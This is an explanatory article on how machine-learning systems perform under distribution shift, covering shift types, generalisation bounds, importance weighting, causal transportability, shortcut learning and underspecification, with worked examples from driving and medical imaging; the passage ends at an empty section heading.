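# How machine-learning systems perform in conditions they were not trained or tested on

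## Untrained, untested and new: what the words mean

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. To make a program that recognises pneumonia on a chest X-ray, developers collect X-rays that doctors have already diagnosed, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model (its parameters) until the model's answers agree closely with the doctors'. The model is then used on X-rays that have no diagnosis yet. These often come from a hospital with a different scanner, a later year, or patients unlike those in the original collection. The model may do worse on them, equally well, or better. Researchers call this the problem of out-of-distribution generalisation, and hospitals, carmakers and regulators face it whenever they must decide whether a system should be used somewhere it has no record.

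Several words that people use in such decisions, including "untested" and "validated", have more than one meaning, so the same phrase can express quite different claims.

### Training, testing and validation

*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard picture. In it, X is an input, such as an X-ray, and Y is the correct answer, or label. The training cases come independently from one probability distribution, P_train(X, Y), which fixes how common each pairing of input and label is. A loss function measures how far the model's answer is from the label. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the model with the lowest average loss on the training cases. But the developer cares about the average loss on the cases met in use, which come from a distribution P_use(X, Y).

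A low loss on the training cases proves little by itself, since a large enough model can memorise them. Developers therefore split their labelled cases at random, train on one part and hold the other back as a test set. If the model gets 90% of 1,000 held-out cases right, its accuracy over all cases of that kind very probably lies within about two percentage points of 90%. This inference is sound because the random split gives both parts the same distribution. Expecting the same accuracy in actual use requires a further assumption, that cases in use follow the same distribution as the training cases (P_use = P_train), which a random split cannot guarantee. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, note that system developers often make this "closed-world assumption" anyway.

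Cases from the training distribution are in-distribution (ID), and cases from any other distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD). New cases can be ID. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) gives the example of a translation program trained and tested on United Nations documents. The test documents are ID even though they are new to the program, but text messages would be OOD.

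"Validation" has two meanings in this field. Machine-learning developers usually hold back a second portion of their data, the validation set, for tuning the system while they build it. They might train twenty versions of a model with different settings, compare them on the validation set and keep the best. In medicine and safety engineering, to validate a system is to measure the finished product's performance in a stated condition, and external validation means doing so with data from a place, population or period that supplied no training data. This second meaning is the one that matters for an untested condition. A score from tuning cannot replace such a measurement, even in the familiar condition. Suppose all twenty versions have a true accuracy of 80% and make their mistakes independently. On a validation set of 100 cases, the best of them will score around 87% by luck alone. The two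 uses are easily merged, as in Hodge and colleagues' description of a "verification set" that serves both for tuning and as the "unseen" test set.

### Trained on snow, tested in snow

People often confuse whether a model was trained on a condition with whether anyone has measured its performance in that condition. A driving system, for example, may have been trained on images of snowy roads but never tested on them.

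| | Someone has measured it in snow | Nobody has measured it in snow |
|---|---|---|
| **Training included snow** | It had snowy examples to learn from, and its performance is known. | It had snowy examples to learn from. How much it learned is unknown. |
| **Training had no snow** | It relies on what it learned elsewhere. Its performance is known, and may be good or bad. | It relies on what it learned elsewhere. How far that carries is unknown. |

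Only the difference between the rows affects how the car drives. Training on snow changes the model's parameters, but testing on snow does not. If engineers copy a finished model and test only one copy on a snowy track, the two copies will still respond identically to the same input, so the engineers will learn about both from the one test.

Testing a car in snow does not itself change how it drives, but in practice engineers respond to a bad result. They collect more snowy miles and retrain the model, or they keep the cars off the road when it snows. Retraining makes tested systems drive better, on average, than untested ones, and so does releasing only the models that pass. A missing test can therefore be a fair reason to wonder about a firm's whole process.

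Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), a post by Alphabet's robotaxi company, mostly separates training from testing. The company says its software learned from tens of thousands of miles driven in snowy places such as Upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula. Waymo then validates the software through road driving, closed courses and simulation before it expands service. Yet the post also describes the closed-course work as "teaching" the system to handle a loss of traction on ice. A test track can be used for training or testing, but miles used for training cannot also serve as a held-out test.

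Public discussion uses these words more loosely. Waymo began opening driverless rides to the public in Denver in September 2026, Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. That July, some local readers had complained to Mitchell (2026), in *Reader*, that Waymo had not had a real winter to test in, which is a point about measurement. Another complaint was that the cars cannot handle snow, which is a point about the cars themselves. The first complaint could be right even if the second is wrong. *Waymo is coming to Toronto. Will its self-driving cars be winter-ready?* (Hughes, 2026) quotes experts as saying that the system will need more training data and time, which is a claim about training, the rows of the table. WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) treats the coming Detroit winter as a test of cars that have run mostly in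 warmer places, which is a point about testing, the columns.

Safety engineers make a comparable distinction in ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022). The standard covers hazards that arise from shortcomings in the design rather than from broken components, and it has separate clauses for evaluating known and unknown scenarios. Ansys' *What is SOTIF*, a guide from an engineering-software company, explains that the standard classifies scenarios as safe or unsafe and as known or unknown. A vehicle may therefore safely handle a scenario that nobody has identified.

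The rows of the table are less clear-cut than they look. Waymo describes snow as a spectrum from a light dusting to a whiteout, with icy patches and roadside snowbanks, and tens of thousands of miles of driving could include a lot of one condition and hardly any of another. It is therefore useful to consider coverage, the extent to which the training data contain cases like those met in use. Even coverage does not guarantee that a model will learn a case. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic sign that the model may never learn because it appears in only a few training images. They add that poorly chosen training settings can leave the same kind of gap.

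### Three kinds of shift

A distribution shift is any difference between P_train and P_use. The usual classification starts from two ways of factoring the same distribution:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

Here P(Y|X) is the probability of each label given the input, and P(X|Y) the probability of each input given the label.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the probability of each label given the input, P(Y|X), stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The night images are darker, but an image of a pedestrian still has the same label.

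In label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) does not. If a hospital moves a pneumonia model from a screening clinic to an emergency department, a larger share of the patients will have pneumonia, but the disease will look the same on film. P(Y|X) also changes, because the same faint shadow is more likely to be pneumonia where the disease is more common.

In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes because the labelling changes; in the strict form that Hodge and colleagues use, P(X) stays the same. If a medical body lowers the blood pressure at which doctors diagnose hypertension, some patients with unchanged readings get a different label. Concept shift is harder on a model than covariate shift because it causes errors even in a model that had learned the right answer to every possible input. Such a model would stay correct under covariate shift, but would misdiagnose some patients once the threshold changed.

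Real changes usually combine covariate shift and concept shift. Hodge and colleagues list an American car exported to Britain among the causes of covariate shift, since the vehicles, weather and road layouts differ. But the move also involves concept shift, because the British drive on the left, so the correct position on an identical-looking stretch of road is different.

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) covers systems that learn by acting and receiving rewards. It divides each step into five parts that can change: the starting situation, the observation, the execution of the chosen action, the response of the environment, and the reward. Snow also combines changes to at least two of these parts, because it hides objects from a car's cameras and lengthens the stopping distance for the same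 pressure on the brakes. A car could cope with the hidden objects and still slide when it brakes. In the benchmarks and small simulated experiments that Wibowo and colleagues examined, no method did best under every kind of change, and they conclude that strong performance under one shift does not establish robustness under others. They also define a shift as a difference in conditions, so whether performance falls as a result has to be checked separately.

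### Out of which distribution?

Read literally, the definition makes nearly everything OOD, because no two months of hospital patients have exactly the same distribution. Writers therefore count only the differences they care about, and these vary. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that some use the term only for entirely new classes of object, while others also include changes of style, context or domain. If the training set showed bicycles only by day, a night-time photograph of an ordinary bicycle is ID for the first group and OOD for the second.

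Whether a case is OOD also depends on the level of description. For a model trained on one hospital's patients, a second hospital is OOD. But if the developers trained it on data from forty hospitals chosen at random from all those in the country, the forty-first is new but is also another draw from the same distribution of hospitals. Hodge and colleagues also distinguish between cases outside what the model has learned and cases outside the operational design domain, the range of conditions for which the engineers intend the system. For a car intended for the European market, a Chinese road sign is outside that domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may still be OOD for the model.

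During a storm in November 2026, several Waymo cars in San Francisco could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams, so the company paused its service there (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). A year earlier, Waymo had written that its system successfully navigates rain. The condition was familiar if described as "San Francisco in the rain", but it may not have been if described as "a flooded street", and an outsider cannot check without knowing what was in the training data.

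That difficulty is severe for large language models, which learn from enormous collections of text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that the training mixture is usually opaque, which makes it hard to say which distributions it covers. Researchers have two partial solutions. One is to use a small model trained on known data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) does this with TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories that should contain practically no spelling mistakes. A model trained only on these stories should have seen almost no typos, and the experimenters can add as many as they like. The other solution is to infer what the training data covers. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, estimates the overlap between its unusual images and the training data of open models. It finds, with 95% confidence, that at least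 90% of such models have an overlap of no more than 5%. The benchmark also uses this result in its argument about closed models, which depends on the assumption that they learn from similar material.

### Worse than what?

"It performs worse in snow" can mean three things. Suppose, with invented figures, that a driving system has one crash per million miles on dry roads and three in snow, while human drivers have four on dry roads and eight in snow. The system does worse in snow than in its familiar condition. It does not do worse than the alternative, if the alternative is a human driver on the same snowy road. (If the alternative is to stay at home, the comparison comes out differently.)

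Whether the system performs too badly to use is a separate question, which depends on a threshold. ISO calls this threshold an acceptance criterion and defines it by the absence of an unreasonable level of risk. One of its examples derives a reasonable accident rate per kilometre from traffic statistics. The imaginary system's crash rate triples in snow, though it crashes less often than the human drivers. It would be unfit for snow under a limit of two crashes per million miles but acceptable under a limit of five.

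The first claim requires measurements of the system in both conditions, and the second requires a measurement of the alternative in the new condition. The third requires someone to decide how much risk is tolerable, which data about the system cannot settle. Waymo made this kind of decision when it paused in San Francisco.

### Ranking cases and getting the probabilities right

Even a simple comparison of a model's performance in new and familiar conditions depends on what one measures. Many medical models output a probability of disease, and researchers commonly judge them by AUROC and calibration. AUROC, which medical papers often call the c-statistic, is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match observed frequencies.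 If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients to whom it assigns a 20% risk should have the disease.

AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, so halving every predicted risk leaves it unchanged but ruins the calibration. Label shift can have a similar effect even when the model stays the same. For example, a well-calibrated model might be moved from a hospital where 10% of patients have the disease to one where 30% do, with the disease looking the same in both. AUROC stays the same because it compares sick patients with healthy ones, and neither group looks different. But by Bayes' rule, patients to whom the model assigns a 20% risk now have a true risk of about 49%. A doctor who treats only patients with a predicted risk above 30% would not treat any of them.

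AUROC can also fall while calibration stays perfect. If half of a hospital's patients have a 10% risk and half have a 90% risk, a model that assigns every patient the correct risk has an AUROC of 0.90. If the same model also assigns every patient the correct risk at a second hospital, where half have a 40% risk and half have a 60% risk, its AUROC there is 0.60. Its risk estimates are just as accurate, but the second hospital's patients are harder to tell apart because their risks are more alike.

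## What can be deduced about an unseen condition

Developers who have measured a model's accuracy only in a familiar condition can sometimes use mathematics to narrow down its accuracy in a new one. How much they can narrow it down depends on what they know about how the two conditions are related.

### How much accuracy can change

The simplest result uses the total variation distance (TV), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no cases in common. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, give the usual form of the guarantee:

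|acc_ID − acc_OOD| ≤ TV(P_train, P_use)

Here acc_ID and acc_OOD are the model's accuracies on the two distributions. The bound holds because "the model answers correctly" is an event, so its probability can differ between the two distributions by at most the largest difference for any event.

An imaginary camera system misclassifies 2% of daytime images and 10% of night-time images. Its developers trained and tested it on 90% day and 10% night images, where its error is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%. A taxi firm then uses it half by day and half at night. If the day images and the night images each look the same as before, only the proportions have changed, and the error is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%. The total variation distance is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the bound allows accuracy to change by up to 40 percentage points, although it actually changes by 3.2.

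The bound is this loose because it must hold for every model, including one that is always right by day and always wrong at night. That model's error would rise from 10% to 50%, the full 40 points the bound allows. The camera system's error differs by only 8 points between day and night, so moving 40% of the images from day to night adds 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 points to its error.

The bound also doesn't show whether the error will rise or fall. If the firm drives only by day, the error falls from 2.8% to 2%. If the developers had started from the even split and the firm drove 90% by day, the error would fall by 3.2 points instead of rising by 3.2, but the distance would still be 0.4.

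### When no single model suits both conditions

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, point out two drawbacks of total variation. Nobody can estimate it accurately from a finite sample of an arbitrary distribution. It also counts every difference between the distributions, even one that could not affect the errors of any classifier under consideration. They therefore derive a bound for classifiers from a chosen family H, such as all linear classifiers. For any classifier h in the family,

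err_OOD(h) ≤ err_ID(h) + ½ d_HΔH(P_train, P_use) + λ

One example is a spam filter that learns from existing users' mail and then filters a new user's mail. The term err_ID(h) is the filter's error on the existing users' mail.

The divergence, ½ d_HΔH, compares how often two filters in the family disagree on the old mail with how often they disagree on the new. It is the largest difference between those two rates for any pair of filters. It is large if two filters agree on almost all the old mail but disagree on much of the new, since the old mail then gives little help in choosing between them. Counting disagreements requires no labels, so developers can estimate the divergence from unlabelled mail.

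The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of the old and new error rates that any single filter in the family can achieve. Suppose two users receive identical mail, of which 20% is newsletters, and only the first user regards newsletters as spam. A filter that uses only the message will be wrong about each newsletter for one user or the other, so λ is at least 20%. The divergence is zero because the mail is the same. A filter that is perfect for the first user has an error of 20% for the second, which is the most the bound allows (0 + 0 + 20%). This is the concept shift described in the previous section, and it explains why *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) warns that making two sets of data look more alike may not be enough if no classifier does well on both.

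The proof compares h with the best joint filter, h*. On the new mail, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the new mail exceeds their rate on the old mail by at most the divergence term. On the old mail, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. The error rate of h on the new mail is therefore at most the sum of its error rate on the old mail, the divergence term, and λ, which is the sum of h*'s error rates on the old and new mail.

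Exchanging the old and new conditions in the proof gives the same limit on a fall in error as on a rise, so this bound does not show which will happen either. A large λ does justify predicting failure, because every filter's two error rates add up to at least λ. In the newsletter example, a filter with a 2% error for the first user must have an error of at least 18% for the second. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) notes that if λ is too large, a classifier trained in the old condition can never be approximately correct in the new one. But predicting failure in the newsletter example requires knowing how the second user labels newsletters. Ben-David and colleagues assume that λ is small, and checking this would require labelled cases from the new condition.

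The bound is also a poor numerical forecast. When developers estimate the divergence from samples, they must add an allowance for sampling error. For linear classifiers with 100 input features, and 100,000 unlabelled messages from each condition, Ben-David and colleagues' formula gives an allowance of about 63 percentage points (at 95% confidence). Miller and colleagues add that such bounds can make out-of-distribution accuracy predictable only by constraining it to be close to in-distribution accuracy. In many of their experiments, the two clearly differed, but out-of-distribution accuracy still followed a regular trend.

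### Familiar cases in new proportions

A much sharper deduction is possible when the new condition contains only familiar kinds of case, in different proportions. Importance weighting, which *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) credits to a paper that Shimodaira published in 2000, counts each familiar case according to how much more common it is in the new condition:

err_OOD = E_train[w(X) · loss(f(X), Y)], where w(x) = P_use(x) / P_train(x)

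E_train is the average over the training distribution, which developers estimate from held-out cases. The loss is 1 when the model f makes a mistake and 0 when it answers correctly. This form of the formula holds under covariate shift, but under label shift the weight depends on the label instead. In the previous section's example, where the share of patients with the disease rises from 10% to 30%, each sick patient gets a weight of 3 and each healthy patient gets a weight of 7/9.

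For the taxi firm, each daytime image has a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 5/9 and each night-time image a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The estimated error is 0.9 × 5/9 × 2% + 0.1 × 5 × 10% = 6%, which is exactly right. If the developers know only the overall error of 2.8%, and not the separate day and night errors, they can still use the weights to calculate a range. If all the mistakes were on daytime images, the error in the even split would be 2.8% × 5/9, or about 1.6%. If all of them were on night-time images, it would be 2.8% × 5 = 14%. The error in the even split could therefore be lower or higher than the original 2.8%, but this range is much narrower than the 0% to 42.8% allowed by the total variation bound.

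Reweighting becomes unreliable when a kind of case is rare in the old data. With only 10 night-time images among 10,000, each would have a weight of 500, and a single mistake on one of them would add 5 percentage points to the estimated error rate. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) describes the same problem in training, where a few heavily weighted cases, or even one, can dominate what the model learns.

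If the new condition includes fog, which the old data never contained, the method fails. P_train is zero for a foggy image, so computing its weight would mean dividing by zero, and the old data has no foggy images to weight. Suppose the firm now drives 45% by day, 45% at night and 10% in fog. The weighted mistakes on the old images add up to 5.4%, but this total leaves out any mistakes in fog. The true error could be anything from 5.4% to 15.4%, and more images of clear days and nights would not narrow that range. For driving in fog alone, the total variation distance is 1, so the basic bound allows any error from 0% to 100%.

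*Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) treats importance weighting as a solution only when the training distribution covers every kind of case met in use. The paper extends the method by separating out the uncovered cases and handling them as an ordinary classification problem. This requires labelled examples of those cases, so the taxi firm would need to collect labelled foggy images.

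*From Approximation to Emergence* proves that no method can guarantee success in an unseen condition without further assumptions. Two worlds could be identical in clear weather but differ in fog, where a pale upright shape is usually a pedestrian in one world and a signpost in the other. Developers in both worlds would collect the same clear-weather data and train the same model, so whatever it answered about pale shapes in fog would usually be right in one world and wrong in the other. Because the model would usually be right in one of them, the proof gives no reason to expect failure.

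### The no-free-lunch theorems

Computer scientists proved more general results of this kind in the 1990s, and people sometimes cite them as showing that a model cannot be expected to work beyond its data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain them with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. A learner has tasted six kinds and must predict whether each of the other two is tasty. Whatever it predicts, it is right about both kinds under one of the four possible answers, about one kind under two of them, and about neither under the last. Averaged over the four, it is right half the time, the same as random guessing. This is true of every learning method, even one that always predicts the opposite of the pattern it has seen.

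The calculation gives all four answers equal weight. The theorems likewise average over every possible labelling of the cases, as if each were equally likely. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) illustrates how strange this assumption is: after a thousand years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow would be just as likely as a blue one. Past cases would then carry no information about new ones, so every method does equally badly.

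The assumption that all labellings are equally likely also conflicts with how models perform in familiar conditions. The theorems cover every case outside the training set, including the next patient at the familiar hospital. If the assumption were true, models would do no better than chance on held-out test sets, and they routinely do far better. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) provide more direct evidence in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. Almost no random labelling can be described much more briefly than by listing all its labels. Yet when Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of standard image collections, the result was far shorter than the list, even counting the description of the network. They also reshaped tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images and trained networks designed for photographs on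 them. The networks learned rules that provably carried over to new rows.

So the theorems do not show that generalisation fails in the real world, though the evidence from Goldblum and colleagues does not establish that a particular model will work in fog. They distinguish between problems that a learning method cannot learn well and out-of-distribution cases on which a trained model fails.

David Wolpert, who proved some of the original theorems, does not claim that all labellings are equally likely. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) he writes that a method's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems that arise in the world. He adds that pointing out that the world is regular does not by itself establish which method suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert has given no good reason to weigh all possible situations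 equally, or to assign them probabilities at all. They accept a weaker conclusion that needs no such weighting, which is that every method that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another method does well. Any expectation of success or failure on unseen cases therefore includes an assumption that the data did not supply.

### Causal assumptions that carry a result across

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out which assumptions are sufficient for a treatment effect found in one population to carry over to another. They observe that writing on this subject mainly lists "threats", which are reasons why a finding might not carry over, and rarely states "licensing assumptions", the conditions under which it would. They suggest that threats are safer to cite because a researcher who spells out an assumption invites criticism of it.

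In their main example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and measure the results for each age group. They want to know what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older. If the results at each age are the same in both cities, then

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z)

P refers to Los Angeles and P* to New York, y is the outcome, and z is age. The expression do(x) means that experimenters assign treatment x rather than observe people who chose it. Suppose 60% of treated people under fifty recover, and 30% of older people do. If 70% of people in Los Angeles are under fifty, 51% of those treated there will recover. If only half of New Yorkers are under fifty, 45% of those treated there will recover. The arithmetic is the same as for day and night driving, and it is valid only if recovery rates at each age are the same in both cities.

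Suppose the researchers recorded language skill instead of age and found that it differs between the cities. Skill has no influence on the treatment's effect, but it is correlated with age, which does. If skill levels differ because New Yorkers are older, the researchers should adjust the Los Angeles result. If the two cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers acquire the skill younger, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and adjusting it would introduce an error. The data on treatment, outcome and skill can be identical in both cases, so collecting more of it would not show which case is true. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that whether a result can be applied to another population, which they call transportability, depends on causes and cannot be determined from statistics alone.

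A selection diagram represents the necessary knowledge. Arrows run from causes to effects, and a square marks each variable whose mechanism may differ between the populations. In the age example, there is a square at age and none at the outcome, which means assuming that people of the same age respond alike. Researchers may reweight by characteristics measured before treatment if, among people given the same treatment, knowing the city would not help predict the outcome once those characteristics are known. If every variable has a square, the trial in the first city contributes nothing. The formula also changes when the treatment itself alters z, as a heart drug might alter cholesterol. The weights must then reflect the cholesterol levels that the treatment produces in the new population.

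The same reasoning applies to a model's error rates, although Pearl and Bareinboim mainly discuss treatment effects. For the camera system, the hour of the day is a proxy, like language skill. It goes along with darkness, which is what affects the camera. Reweighting by the hour works for a city whose nights are equally dark. In northern Norway in June it is light at midnight, so the 10% error for night driving does not carry over, and a forecast based on the hour would probably predict too many mistakes. Invariance-based training methods are meant to make a model rely on relationships that stay the same across such changes.

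The main weakness of the approach is that it requires knowing, at least roughly, where the two populations may differ. If the diagram is wrong, it will support wrong conclusions. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that researchers may have only part of this knowledge, but argue that an explicit diagram at least lets other researchers see which assumption to dispute.

### A stated relation between old and new

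Ben-David and colleagues explain that an absolute limit on error would require a specific relationship between the old and new distributions. They assume none, so their bound contains the unknown λ. Given such a relationship, people can deduce a good deal about an untested condition such as fog.

A system's performance in an untested condition can sometimes be deduced from how the condition changes the input and how the system uses that input. Suppose a system detects pedestrians by radar alone, fog does not alter the radar signal, and the traffic is the same as in clear weather. Its error in fog must then equal its error in clear weather. If a system instead uses only a camera, and the fog is so thick that every image is the same uniform grey, it will give the same answer every time. If that answer is "no pedestrian", it will miss every pedestrian.

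Someone who knows only that a system's training data contained no fog cannot deduce whether the system will succeed or fail in fog. They may still have other evidence, such as how similar systems have performed in fog, but it would support only an estimate of what is likely.

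## Why a system may fail in a new condition

A model can learn a rule that works only because of some circumstance in its training data, and the rule fails in a new condition that lacks that circumstance. A small calculation shows how ordinary training produces such a rule, and why a change in conditions can make one model fail without affecting another.

### Two cues for one label

Suppose a model must decide whether a photograph shows a cow or a camel, and the training data contain equal numbers of each. The model can use two cues, the animal's shape and the background. The shape indicates the correct label in 80% of the photographs, because many of the animals are small or half hidden. The background indicates it in 95%, because most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand. The cues are independent given the label, so among the cows, for example, a misleading background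 is equally common whether or not the shape is misleading.

By Bayes' rule, the best way to combine the cues is to give each one a weight equal to the logarithm of its odds of being right:

shape: ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39

background: ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94

The model adds the weight of each cue that points to a cow, subtracts the weight of each cue that points to a camel, and classifies the photograph as a cow if the total is positive. The background has a larger weight than the shape, so the model's classification always matches the background. The two cues conflict in 23% of the photographs, and the background is right in 83% of those. This rule is 95% accurate on the training distribution, and no other way of using the two cues is more accurate.

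If the model is used in a zoo where both animals stand on grass and sand equally often, its accuracy falls to 50%. If the backgrounds are reversed, so that they match the label only 5% of the time, its accuracy is 5%. In a region where the background matches the label 99% of the time, its accuracy rises to 99%. A rule based on shape alone would be 80% accurate in all these places, but empirical risk minimisation would not produce it, because its error on the training data is 20%, compared with 5% for the rule based on background.

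If the photographs are sharper and the shape agrees with the label 97% of the time, the shape's weight rises to ln(0.97 / 0.03) = 3.48. This is more than the background's 2.94, so the best rule follows the shape whenever the two conflict.

| | Accuracy in training (background right 95% of the time) | Accuracy with an uninformative background (50%) | Accuracy with a reversed background (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
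| **Shape right 80% of the time** | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| **Shape right 97% of the time** | 97% | 97% | 97% |

The two models differ by only two points in the familiar condition. Even someone who knew exactly how the backgrounds had changed could not predict whether a model would fail without knowing which cue it followed.

### Shortcuts in trained networks

The background rule is a shortcut, a learned rule that relies on a spurious correlation. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that shortcuts cause many failures of neural networks that seem unrelated. Its example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When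 the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to classify the shapes by location.

A rule based on shape would also have passed the first test, as would a rule that counted white pixels, because the moons were smaller. A test set drawn from the training distribution cannot show which of these rules the system learned.

Real networks often use a mixture of cues. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, trained a network on Waterbirds, a standard set of images labeled by type of bird, with land or water in the background. The background matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images, as in the cow example, and only 56 images show a waterbird on land. After ordinary training, the network correctly classified 99.7% of landbirds on land but only 57.3% of waterbirds on land. A rule that used only the background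 would have misclassified every waterbird on land, so the network had also learned something about the birds.

Kumar then retrained the network from the same starting point, but sampled each combination of bird and background equally often. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose to 85.8%, while accuracy on landbirds on land fell only to 96.8%. The original images therefore contained enough information to learn a much better rule, although this was a single training run on one dataset.

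This remedy requires each image to be labeled with its background. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared several methods of correcting shortcuts and found that the need for such labels limits the use of many of them. Developers may also have too few exceptional images, such as waterbirds on land, to choose a method's settings reliably.

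### The hip-fracture study

In medicine, the "background" can include how a hospital treats its patients. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues trained a model on 17,587 hip X-rays from a New York hospital system (*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, 2019). On held-out X-rays from the same system, the model detected fractures with an AUROC of 0.78.

The researchers also trained models to predict other facts from the X-rays. These models could identify the type of scanner almost perfectly (an AUROC of 1.00, after rounding) and could often tell whether the X-ray had been ordered as a priority (0.79). Most of these facts were associated with fractures. A model that used only information about the hospital's procedures predicted fractures with an AUROC of 0.89. The fracture model could therefore have scored 0.78 by recognising the circumstances in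 which the hospital took each X-ray.

To find out, Badgeley and colleagues built new test sets from the held-out X-rays. They paired each X-ray that showed a fracture with one that did not, from a patient who was similar in certain respects.

| How the researchers chose the X-rays without fractures | AUROC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables (age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls) | 0.67 |
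| Matched on patient variables and hospital process variables (such as scanner and priority) | 0.52 |

The last result is indistinguishable from chance, since its 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58 includes 0.5. Matching makes the patients more alike, which can itself lower AUROC, but it does not make fractures harder to see on the X-rays. A model that recognised fractures directly should still have ranked many of the X-rays with fractures above those without.

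The researchers repeated the procedure on a model that Gale and colleagues had developed in Adelaide. Its AUROC was 0.99 with both random selection and full matching, although the Australian data had fewer variables to match on. The Adelaide model was trained on about twice as many X-rays, and 12% of them showed fractures, compared with 3% in New York. It also cropped each X-ray to the hip joint and processed it at a much higher resolution. The study cannot show which of these differences mattered most. But the contrast between the models resembles the two rows of the cow example, because the New York model recognized the fracture itself only weakly and relied on other cues, while the Adelaide model recognized it well.

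A model can perform worse at a new hospital simply because the hospital uses a different scanner, even a better one. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model can perform worse when its inputs are more precise than those in its training data. One reason is that a model trained on noisy readings learns to give them little weight, which is too little once the readings are precise.

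### Underspecification

In the first cow example, the training data favoured the background rule, so every well-trained model would have the same defect. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes another cause of failure, in which the data do not favour any one rule. Suppose that the animal's shape always matches the label, every cow stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. A shape rule and a background rule would both score 100% in training and on held-out photographs. If the backgrounds were then reversed, the shape rule would still score 100%, but the background rule would score 0%.

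Training is underspecified when it could produce many models that do equally well on held-out cases but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues give a simple example from epidemiology. In a standard model of an epidemic, early infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person remains infectious. The growth rate is 0.2 if β = 0.3 and D = 10, and also if β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both pairs of values fit the early case counts equally well, so a forecaster who has only those counts cannot tell whether about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, as the first pair implies, or about 5%, as the second does.

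For neural networks, the choice between such solutions can depend on the random seed, a number that determines arbitrary details of training such as the initial parameters. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs, changing only the seed. They then compared the copies on the standard test images and on severely distorted versions of them.

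| Test images | Mean accuracy of the 50 networks | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |

The networks scored nearly the same on the standard test, but their scores on pixelated images varied more than twenty times as much. A network two standard deviations above the mean would get about 25% of the pixelated images right, and one two standard deviations below it about 15%. Their standard scores did not clearly indicate which would do better. The seed explains only these differences between networks. All of them did far worse on pixelated images than on standard ones, so that drop must have a shared cause.

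D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in a system for detecting diabetic eye disease. They trained ten versions that differed only in the random starting point of the last stage of training, then tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. AUROC varied more between the versions on this camera than on the standard test. Two versions had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one.

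A test result applies to exact copies of the tested model, but not necessarily to a retrained version. The retrained version may get the same score on the standard test and still perform better or worse than the old one with an unfamiliar camera.

### When training picks up a shortcut

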